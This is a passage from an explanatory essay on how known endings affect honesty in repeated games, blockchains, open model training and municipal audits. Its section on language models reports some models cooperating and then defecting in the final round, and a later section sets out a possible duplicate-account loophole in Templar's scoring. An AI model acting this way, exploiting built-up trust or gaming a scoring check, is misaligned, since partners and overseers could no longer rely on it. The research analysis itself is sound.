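At first, many of the students switched back and forth between cooperating and cheating. With experience, they settled on threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round or until the partner cheats, and then cheats for the rest of the game. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57 percent in the first match to 89 percent in the last. The shift made the early rounds more cooperative.

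A student who expects the partner to start cheating in round 7 does best to start in round 6. In the easy eight-round game, when cooperation survived round 1, the most common round for it to break down moved one round earlier for every ten matches played. Average cooperation rose from 48 percent in the first match to 61 percent in the eighth, then fell to 52 percent by the thirtieth. Earlier experiments disagreed about whether experience reduces cooperation, partly because they stopped after different numbers of matches.

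Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent, although it was still falling slowly. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. It also fell below 10 percent, in fewer than 50 matches, when the simulated students from the easy eight-round game played with the difficult payoffs. If a model fitted to 30 matches holds for 1,000, the payoffs therefore mattered more than differences in how the students learned.

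In federated learning, a match corresponds to a whole training run. A participant who joins a single run gets no practice of this kind, but an attacker who joins many can learn when to stop being honest.

The results give some support to approximate equilibrium. By the last match of the easy eight-round game, the best plan was to start cheating in round 5 or 6, but students who waited longer lost little on average. However, students did respond to some small gains. Nearly all of them learned to cheat in the last round of the easy game, where cheating a cooperative partner earned an extra 3.6 cents in most sessions.

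Reputation models need some players who are unusually cooperative, or whom others believe to be so. Embrey and colleagues found that students differed in how cooperative they were, though none cooperated unconditionally. Removing the most cooperative students from the simulations had only a limited effect on how quickly cooperation unravelled.

### Random endings and quick responses

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) studied how 390 students in Los Angeles played games with known and random endings. In some sessions, matches lasted exactly four rounds. In others, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the match continued with probability 3/4, which also gives four rounds on average. The table shows cooperation from the fourth match on.

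| Round | Exactly four rounds | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

The gap was already there in round 1, when students in both groups could expect the same number of rounds. By round 4 of the fixed matches, cooperation was close to the 10 percent that Dal Bó found in one-round games.

A random ending helps most when it makes cooperation an equilibrium. With a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium outcome under only one of Dal Bó's two sets of payoffs. Both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds under those payoffs and 3 percent under the other set. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, likewise found that cooperation falls to low levels with experience where no equilibrium supports it. But more than half of Dal Bó's students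 began by cheating even when the continuation probability was 3/4, which was high enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium outcome under both sets of payoffs.

Cooperation can also survive a known end if players can respond quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players change their action at any moment during a 60-second game. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent in most versions. When they divided the game into eight periods, cooperation was less than half as high, but with one-second periods it approached the continuous level. A player who cheats first gains only until the other responds, so a faster response leaves less to gain. This suggests a server can encourage honesty by detecting attacks and responding to them sooner, even if everyone knows when training ends.

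### Reasoning backwards is not enough

The centipede game tests backward induction more directly. Two players take turns with two piles of coins. On each turn, a player either takes the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller one to the other player, or passes both piles across, which doubles them. Suppose the piles start at 4 and 1 and each player has two turns. The second player would take the larger pile on the last turn, so the first player does better by taking it one turn earlier. By the same reasoning for each earlier turn, the first player would take the 4 coins immediately, although both players could earn more by passing for a while.

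In experiments, few people stop at the first opportunity. Most pass several times before someone takes the larger pile. Evidence conflicts on whether chess grandmasters follow the theory. *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reported that every grandmaster tested stopped at the first opportunity, while *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2011) found that none of its sixteen did. A grandmaster who understands the argument may still pass, because passing is the better choice if the other player is likely to pass too.

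In *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust*, Parco, Rapoport and Stein (2002) found that players of a three-person centipede game moved further towards equilibrium with experience when more money was at stake. Experiments with small payments may therefore overstate how long people would stay honest when cheating is lucrative.

### Human attackers and dishonest raters

Many real attackers choose among several targets, unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, who can only cooperate or cheat. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had people play poachers over several weeks against a defender who spread patrols across a wildlife park. The players could see how likely a patrol was in each area. They tended to return to areas like those where they had succeeded and avoid areas like those where they had failed, whereas a poacher maximising expected payoff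 would use the patrol probabilities and ignore the luck of earlier attacks. Kar and colleagues built this habit into a model of attackers, which gave better patrol plans than models without it. A lucky first attack can therefore harm a defender beyond the immediate damage, because it encourages the attacker to try again.

Other experiments study participants whose job is to report honestly. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction, which pays people for reports that nobody can check, based on how each person's report compares with other people's. Honesty is an equilibrium, but there can also be equilibria in which the reports contain no information, such as everyone always giving the same answer. In repeated online games, players often coordinated on these uninformative reports. When pay did not depend on the reports, most players were consistently honest.

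This supports Srivastava and Gujar's argument that designers should judge a protocol by its worst equilibrium. It also raises a concern about federated learning schemes, such as that of Cai and colleagues, that reward clients whose updates resemble everyone else's. But honest reports took the players no more effort than dishonest ones, so flat pay might work less well where honesty requires expensive training.

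### Language models that know the last round

Researchers test language models by describing the game in a prompt, asking for a choice, and adding the result to the prompt for the next round. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used this method with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games. They called the options "F" and "J" to avoid suggestive names. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a programmed opponent cheated once, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round.

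This is the most profitable response to an opponent that keeps cooperating regardless, though it looks unforgiving. When Akata and colleagues added to the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. The version published in 2025 adds games with human players and reports that GPT-4 coordinated better when prompted to think about the other player first.

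A much larger experiment shows how differently newer models treat a last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. The prompt stated that there would be ten rounds and gave the current round number. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, averaged over several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and related games.

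| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent cheated. Its cooperation fell after round 1 mainly because some opponents cheated, and the last round made almost no difference. Affonso suggests that such models may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may just not apply backward induction here. The averages also include a game in which players share a resource that collapses if they take too much. Restraint can be an equilibrium in that game even in a single round, so not all cooperation in round 10 contradicts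 the theory.

Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round 10. Affonso compares this to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a rational player builds trust and exploits it near the end. A simpler explanation requires only one step of backward reasoning. The first four models in the table faced only programmed opponents, such as tit-for-tat. With Affonso's standard payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone cheater and 1 for mutual cheating, cooperating with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then cheating earns 32, while cheating from round 9 or cooperating throughout earns 30. A harder test would pair Gemini with an opponent that also plans to cheat in round 10, in which case Gemini should cheat in round 9.

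GPT-5 Nano's play fits full backward induction, but it would look the same if the model treated every round as a separate game. Comparing play under fixed and random endings can help distinguish these explanations. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) made this comparison with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained to follow instructions, cooperated more under a random ending than a fixed one, by 1.8 to 3.3 game tokens. But it did not cheat more in the last round when the ending was fixed. The paper concludes that the model had learned to associate random endings with cooperation and did not reason back from the end. Smaller models behaved the same way under both endings.

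Huh and Mohapatra (2025) also tested two endings in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, using Google's Gemma 3 model. One game had exactly five rounds and the other a random number from three to six. The comparison reveals little about how models respond to an uncertain ending, because the prompts told the players to aim for a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction also predicts cheating in every round under both endings if the players know there cannot be more than six rounds. The experiment mainly compared ways of giving the players a memory, and players without one reached the equilibrium less often.

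### How far the two kinds of evidence compare

People seem to need practice to do what Gemini 3 Pro did without any. In the earlier experiments with eight or ten rounds that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, between 14 and 37 percent of people cooperated in the last round of their first match. Affonso, citing Embrey and colleagues among others, puts human cooperation in the last round at 10 to 20 percent, but in Embrey and colleagues' own experiment it was between 4 and 10 percent in the first fifteen matches and 3 to 4 percent after that. Opus 4.6 therefore cooperated far more at the end than experienced people did, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated far less at the start than people did in any of the eight-round games.

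Results for one model may not apply to its successor. Average cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. A system that relies on a model's tendency to cooperate could therefore become less honest after a routine upgrade, even if the payoffs stay the same.

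Small changes to a prompt can also change which theory applies. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated cooperation rates of 89 to 95 percent as a departure from backward induction. The revised version points out that the prompts had never told the models when the game would end. Continued cooperation can be an equilibrium in that case. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing for such problems by keeping the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the instructions, the assigned persona and the format of the model's memory. Affonso used neutral labels and shuffled the options, but did not test other framings of the games at scale.

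A model can recognise a textbook game despite neutral labels. In one answer quoted in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini identified the prisoner's dilemma and cited tit-for-tat's strong record. It then calculated that a game with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, but the correct figure is 1.33. With the payoffs in that game, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the chance of continuing is at least 50 percent. The chance was 25 percent, so the familiar conclusion in favour of cooperation did not hold. By contrast, when Dal Bó asked people to estimate the length of a game with a random ending, 93 percent gave the correct number or a lower one.

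The stakes also differed. The students took home real money, though a single act of cheating was worth only a few cents, while the language models played for points that existed only in the prompt. A model that cooperates in round 10 may be giving up a gain, or it may not be trying to maximise points at all, and we cannot tell which from its choices alone.

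## What deployed networks and security systems show

The stakes are higher in cryptocurrency networks, which pay anonymous participants who could sometimes earn more by breaking the rules. They also publicly record much of what happens.

### Miners who withhold blocks

Bitcoin and Monero each store transactions in a blockchain, a shared chain of records called blocks. In proof-of-work mining, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. If two miners extend the chain at the same point, it splits into two branches. The other miners continue the longer branch, or the one they received first if both are equally long. Blocks on the abandoned branch earn nothing. An honest miner publishes every block as soon as it finds it.

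Many miners join pools that share their rewards. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a large pool can earn more by keeping its blocks secret for a while. Their strategy, selfish mining, works like this:

- When the pool finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts on the next one.
- If the others find a block while the pool is one ahead, the pool publishes immediately and the two branches compete.
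- If the others find a block while the pool is two ahead, the pool publishes both of its blocks. Everyone switches to the longer branch, and the others' block earns nothing.
- With a longer lead, the pool publishes one block for each block the others find.

The pool wastes some of its own work in order to waste more of everyone else's. Whether this pays depends on the pool's share of computing power, α, and on γ, the share of honest miners who continue the pool's branch when there is a tie. An honest pool earns a share α of the rewards. These are the shares a selfish pool earns according to Eyal and Sirer's formula:

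| Pool's computing power | No honest miners take its side in a tie (γ = 0) | Half take its side (γ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% |

Selfish mining earns a pool more than honest mining if the pool's share of the computing power, α, is above (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), where γ is the fraction of honest computing power that mines on the pool's branch when two branches are equally long. If each pool is treated as a single player, honest mining therefore stops being a Nash equilibrium once any pool has more than a third of the computing power, or a smaller share if the pool can spread its blocks quickly. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between equal branches, which sets γ to 1/2 and the threshold to 25 percent.

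That threshold applies to only one way of cheating. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, computed the best strategy for withholding blocks and found that it lowers the threshold under the random rule to 23.2 percent. When they allowed for network delays, the threshold disappeared, so a miner of any size could gain by deviating. But their proof uses a deviation that occurs only after two long branches have formed, which is rare. For a small miner, honesty may still be an approximate equilibrium with a tiny epsilon.

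A short horizon makes selfish mining less attractive. The strategy raises a pool's share of blocks by getting other miners' blocks discarded, without helping the pool find more of its own. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) points out that this brings no gain until the network lowers the mining difficulty to restore the normal pace of blocks. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks. A pool that cared only about mining rewards and planned to stop before the next adjustment would therefore do better to stay honest, whereas a known last round usually makes cheating more attractive.

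Eyal and Sirer noted in 2013 that some Bitcoin pools had more than 25 percent of the computing power, and at times more than 33 percent. Two years later, Sapirshtein and colleagues wrote that nobody had observed selfish mining on Bitcoin. The pools may have spread their blocks too slowly to profit, or feared damaging a currency they depended on. They may also have mined selfishly without being noticed, since a pool can publish its blocks under many addresses.

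### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks, began a public campaign of selfish mining on Monero. It claimed to have taken control of 51 percent of the network. Monero hides who receives each reward, so *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) identifies Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data, monitoring by Monero users, and keys that Qubic released later.

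Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, an average share of 23.4 percent. Its share passed 50 percent in some hours but never reached 51 percent over a day or a week. They also identified ten periods of sustained selfish mining, in which Qubic's share averaged 28.3 percent. Honest miners almost never built on Qubic's block in a tie, apparently because its blocks reached them late, so the threshold for profitable selfish mining was about one third.

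The results fit that threshold fairly well. In all five periods when Qubic had less than a third of the computing power, its share of accepted blocks was lower than its share of computing power. In the five periods when it had more than a third, it gained twice, broke even once and lost twice. In one of the two losing periods, Qubic's miners repeatedly produced rival blocks at the same point in the chain and so competed with each other.

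About 3,000 blocks lost their place in the chain over the whole study, and roughly 1,200 of them were Qubic's. During the ten periods, Qubic lost about 25 percent of the blocks it found and other miners lost about 15 percent, although selfish mining is supposed to make other miners lose the larger share.

Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so Qubic could return to honest mining after each period and benefit from an easier puzzle. Lee and Kim estimate that this gained it about 462 blocks. Even counting the intervals between periods, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4 percent fewer than the about 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly throughout.

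Both sides also changed their methods during the campaign. Monero users intercepted messages on Qubic's network, reconstructed its secret blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and leaving transactions out of the blocks it shared internally, so the users could no longer reconstruct the blocks in time. A model with one fixed attack and one fixed defence would leave out this adaptation.

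Despite the loss, Qubic may still have acted in its own interests, because a payoff from outside the game can make an attack worthwhile even when the mining rewards favour honesty. Qubic said it used its Monero earnings to buy back its own token and pay bonuses to miners, and the campaign brought it publicity. An attacker may also profit from damaging a rival currency. Qubic's token fell 43 percent between 1 August and 17 October while Monero fell only 1 percent, so there is little sign of such a benefit in the prices, but they don't measure what the publicity was worth to Qubic.

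### Forfeited stakes on Ethereum

Ethereum, another large blockchain, relies on deposits instead of mining. Participants called validators each deposit at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, to take turns proposing blocks and to vote on them. A validator that signs contradictory messages, such as two different blocks for the same time slot, is "slashed", meaning it loses part of its deposit and is removed from the network.

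The signatures solve most of the audit problems that the deposit rule raised. Two contradictory signed messages prove the offence, and anyone who sees both can report it. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) reports that 81 percent of known offences were detected within ten slots, or two minutes. But signatures cannot expose a validator that stays silent or ignores certain transactions, because it signs nothing contradictory.

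The penalty grows with the number of offenders. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, a slashed validator loses an additional share of its deposit equal to three times the share of all deposits slashed within about 18 days before or after. If a quarter of all deposits are slashed, each offender loses another 75 percent of its deposit, and if a third are slashed, it loses the whole deposit. An attacker who controls many validators therefore faces a much heavier penalty per validator than someone acting through one, which helps deter coalitions.

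An isolated offence costs little. The initial penalty used to be 1/32 of the deposit, or 1 ETH for a standard validator. Ethereum's current specification, *Beacon Chain*, sets it at 1/4,096, or about 0.008 ETH. The guide's author had argued for removing this penalty because it mostly hurt small operators who had set up their equipment wrongly. The reduction helps those operators but also makes isolated attacks cheaper.

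Slashing is rare:

| Date | Validators slashed since December 2020 |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 248 |
| February 2024 | 414 |
| September 2025 | Fewer than 500 |

The February 2024 figure comes from Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* and amounts to about 0.035 percent of all validators that had ever made a deposit. The last figure is from the trade publication Unlock BC.

Almost all known slashings on Ethereum look like mistakes. eth2book traces them to operators who ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime, so both machines signed messages for it. On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that 39 belonged to Ankr, which had accidentally started a second copy of them during maintenance. SSV Labs had not found the cause of the other case. The validators used its software, so it had an interest in clearing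 that software, but Ankr confirmed the mistake.

At least one validator has committed a deliberate offence, although Consensys said in 2024 that it knew of none. According to Flashbots' *Post mortem*, in April 2023 a validator exploited a flaw in a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators, and took about $20 million from automated traders. Attacks of this kind require the validator to sign two conflicting blocks and accept the slashing penalty. Sproul notes in *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC* that this is rational whenever the profit exceeds the penalty. The penalty was then usually about 1 ETH, or less than $2,000, and even forfeiting all 32 ETH would have cost the attacker less than $100,000.

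The deposit rule predicts this attack, because Ethereum had set its penalties to protect agreement on the chain rather than the traders' money. Criminal law carried a second, much larger penalty. Prosecutors charged two brothers with stealing $25 million, but their trial ended in a mistrial, as DL News reported.

The low number of slashings doesn't measure how much the deposits deter offences. Standard validator software never signs contradictory messages unless it has a bug or someone runs two copies with the same key, so most operators would have to make a deliberate effort to commit an offence. They might be just as honest without a deposit. Validators can also cheat in some ways without breaking the slashing rules. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) assumes that rational validators never commit a slashable offence and studies how an attacker could exploit their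 rewards instead.

### When bribes are cheap

An attacker who lacks computing power or deposits can try to buy other people's cooperation. With a majority of the computing power, the attacker could rewrite a blockchain's recent history and spend the same money twice. This might destroy the currency's value, so miners would presumably demand compensation for all the future income they would lose.

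Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that small miners would accept bribes far smaller than the future income they would lose if the attack succeeded. A small miner's decision hardly affects whether the attack succeeds, and if it succeeds anyway, the miner loses that income whether or not it takes the bribe. The attacker therefore needs to pay only for the small chance that the miner's help changes the outcome.

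Suppose an attack lasts T blocks, each block earns a reward R, and the miners' future income is worth v block rewards. Compensating the miners in full costs (T + v)R. If each bribed miner has at most a probability f of being decisive, (T + fv)R is enough. Newman uses v = 200,000, about four years of Bitcoin blocks. With T = 100 and f = 0.001, the cost falls from 200,100 block rewards to 300.

Newman then analyses the attack block by block as a game with a fixed number of rounds. Some miners always defend the chain, while the rest want to maximise their income. The attacker promises a payment for each block that helps the attack, and promises more for blocks that matter more to the outcome. Working backwards from the last block, Newman shows that every income-maximising miner always does better by taking the payment. In the game's unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, all of these miners attack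 in every round.

This result assumes that the attacker can commit to its payments, that miners care only about income from mining, and that small miners hold most of the computing power. Splitting large pools into small ones therefore makes this kind of bribery cheaper, even though it protects a network from selfish mining.

Deposits can make bribes much more expensive, because a participant who takes one loses its own money as well as a share in any common loss. In *Cryptoeconomic Security for Data Availability Committees*, Tas and Boneh (2022) study nodes that store data and must supply it on request. If too few respond, the user can complain to a program on a blockchain, which takes deposits from nodes that still fail to answer. They calculate the effect of bribes on 300,000 nodes with deposits of 32 ETH each. Bribes of about 3,200 ETH, then worth $3.9 million, lower the chance of getting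 an answer only from 100 to 99.9 percent, and the attacker has to pay again for every request. At that rate, the attacker would spend around 3.2 million ETH for each request it blocked.

Newman's miners have no such deposit, and no program can easily take away their future income. Both results are theoretical, so they show what rational participants would accept under the stated conditions, but not how often anyone offers such bribes.

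### Strangers paid to train a model

Bittensor is a blockchain that pays participants in tokens for machine-learning work. It has many subnets, each with its own task and rules. On one subnet, Templar, anyone could join the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. The setting closely resembles federated learning, except that participants train on a public dataset and the system pays them for their updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring system, Gauntlet, which ran for 20,000 rounds.

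In each round, participants upload their updates within a short time window. A validator, which on Bittensor is a computer that scores other people's work, then does the following:

- It picks five participants at random and measures how much each update reduces the model's error on random data. It ranks the five and adjusts a long-term rating for each, because results from a single round are noisy.
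- It checks whether each of the five updates helps more on data assigned to that participant than on random data. It keeps a running average of the answers, counting yes as +1 and no as −1.
- It checks a larger group for late or badly formatted updates and outdated copies of the model. Each failure cuts the participant's running average by a quarter.

A participant's score is its rating times its running average. Its payment is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. The system averages only the updates from the 15 participants with the highest scores.

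The assigned data are meant to stop people from copying someone else's update or sending the same update from several accounts. A copied update helps no more on the copier's assigned data than on other data, so its running average and score stay near 0. Paying for improvement also fixes a flaw in the scheme of Commey and colleagues, where a client could be paid for returning the model unchanged.

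The published rules still seem to allow one kind of duplication. Someone with two accounts could train a single update on the data assigned to both and submit it twice. The update should pass each account's test, and both accounts would earn the high rating that comes from using twice as much data. Squaring the scores was supposed to discourage splitting resources among accounts, but this scheme doesn't split them.

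Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system may fail to detect some malicious participants, and that one bad update can do damage before the score falls. To limit the damage, they scale all updates to the same size before combining them. They say this greatly reduced the influence of faulty or malicious participants, but they don't report how many they caught or what those participants tried.

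The finished model is the evidence that the system worked. It scored 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the same as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. It also learned faster per round in the first half of the run, which suggests that some participants did more work than the default program required. The model's quality shows that enough of the top 15 updates were useful, but some participants could still have been paid for little or no work.

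*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a later project that used Gauntlet with stricter rules to train a model with 72 billion parameters. A participant gets a negative score if its update helps more on random data than on its assigned data. The system also scales updates relative to their median size, so an unusually large one cannot dominate. These changes address known ways of cheating, but they do not show how common the cheating was.

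Another subnet, Subnet 9, changed the game its participants play. They used to train competing models separately, but under the design described in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), each participant handles part of a single model. This allows larger models, but it is harder to tell who caused a fault because each participant's results now depend on the others' work.

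Scoring rules encourage honesty only if scores determine pay. Across Bittensor's subnets, *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) found that participants' stakes strongly predicted their earnings, while their performance had only a weak effect. That result is an average and may not hold for Templar. But Templar relies on the validator with the largest stake to supply the official copy of the model and the list of the top 15, so a dishonest validator in that position could do far more harm than a dishonest participant.

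### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Miners, validators and participants in open training can usually leave when they choose, so researchers cannot tell who knew that a round would be their last. Last rounds are easier to observe in a Brazilian inspection programme. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. The lottery served the same purpose as Maschler's roulette wheel.

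The lottery picked some municipalities more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used these repeat audits in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* to estimate that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent, mainly because officials came to expect legal consequences. The estimate excludes any deterrent effect the lottery had on every municipality from the start, so the whole programme may have reduced corruption by more.

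Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so a second-term mayor cannot run for immediate re-election. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Ferraz and Finan found from the audit reports that mayors who could still be re-elected misappropriated 27 percent less money than those who could not. Mayors who win a second term may differ in other ways, such as experience, so the known end may not explain the whole gap. But the gap was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption. The deposit rule predicts this pattern, since courts can still punish a mayor who has left office.
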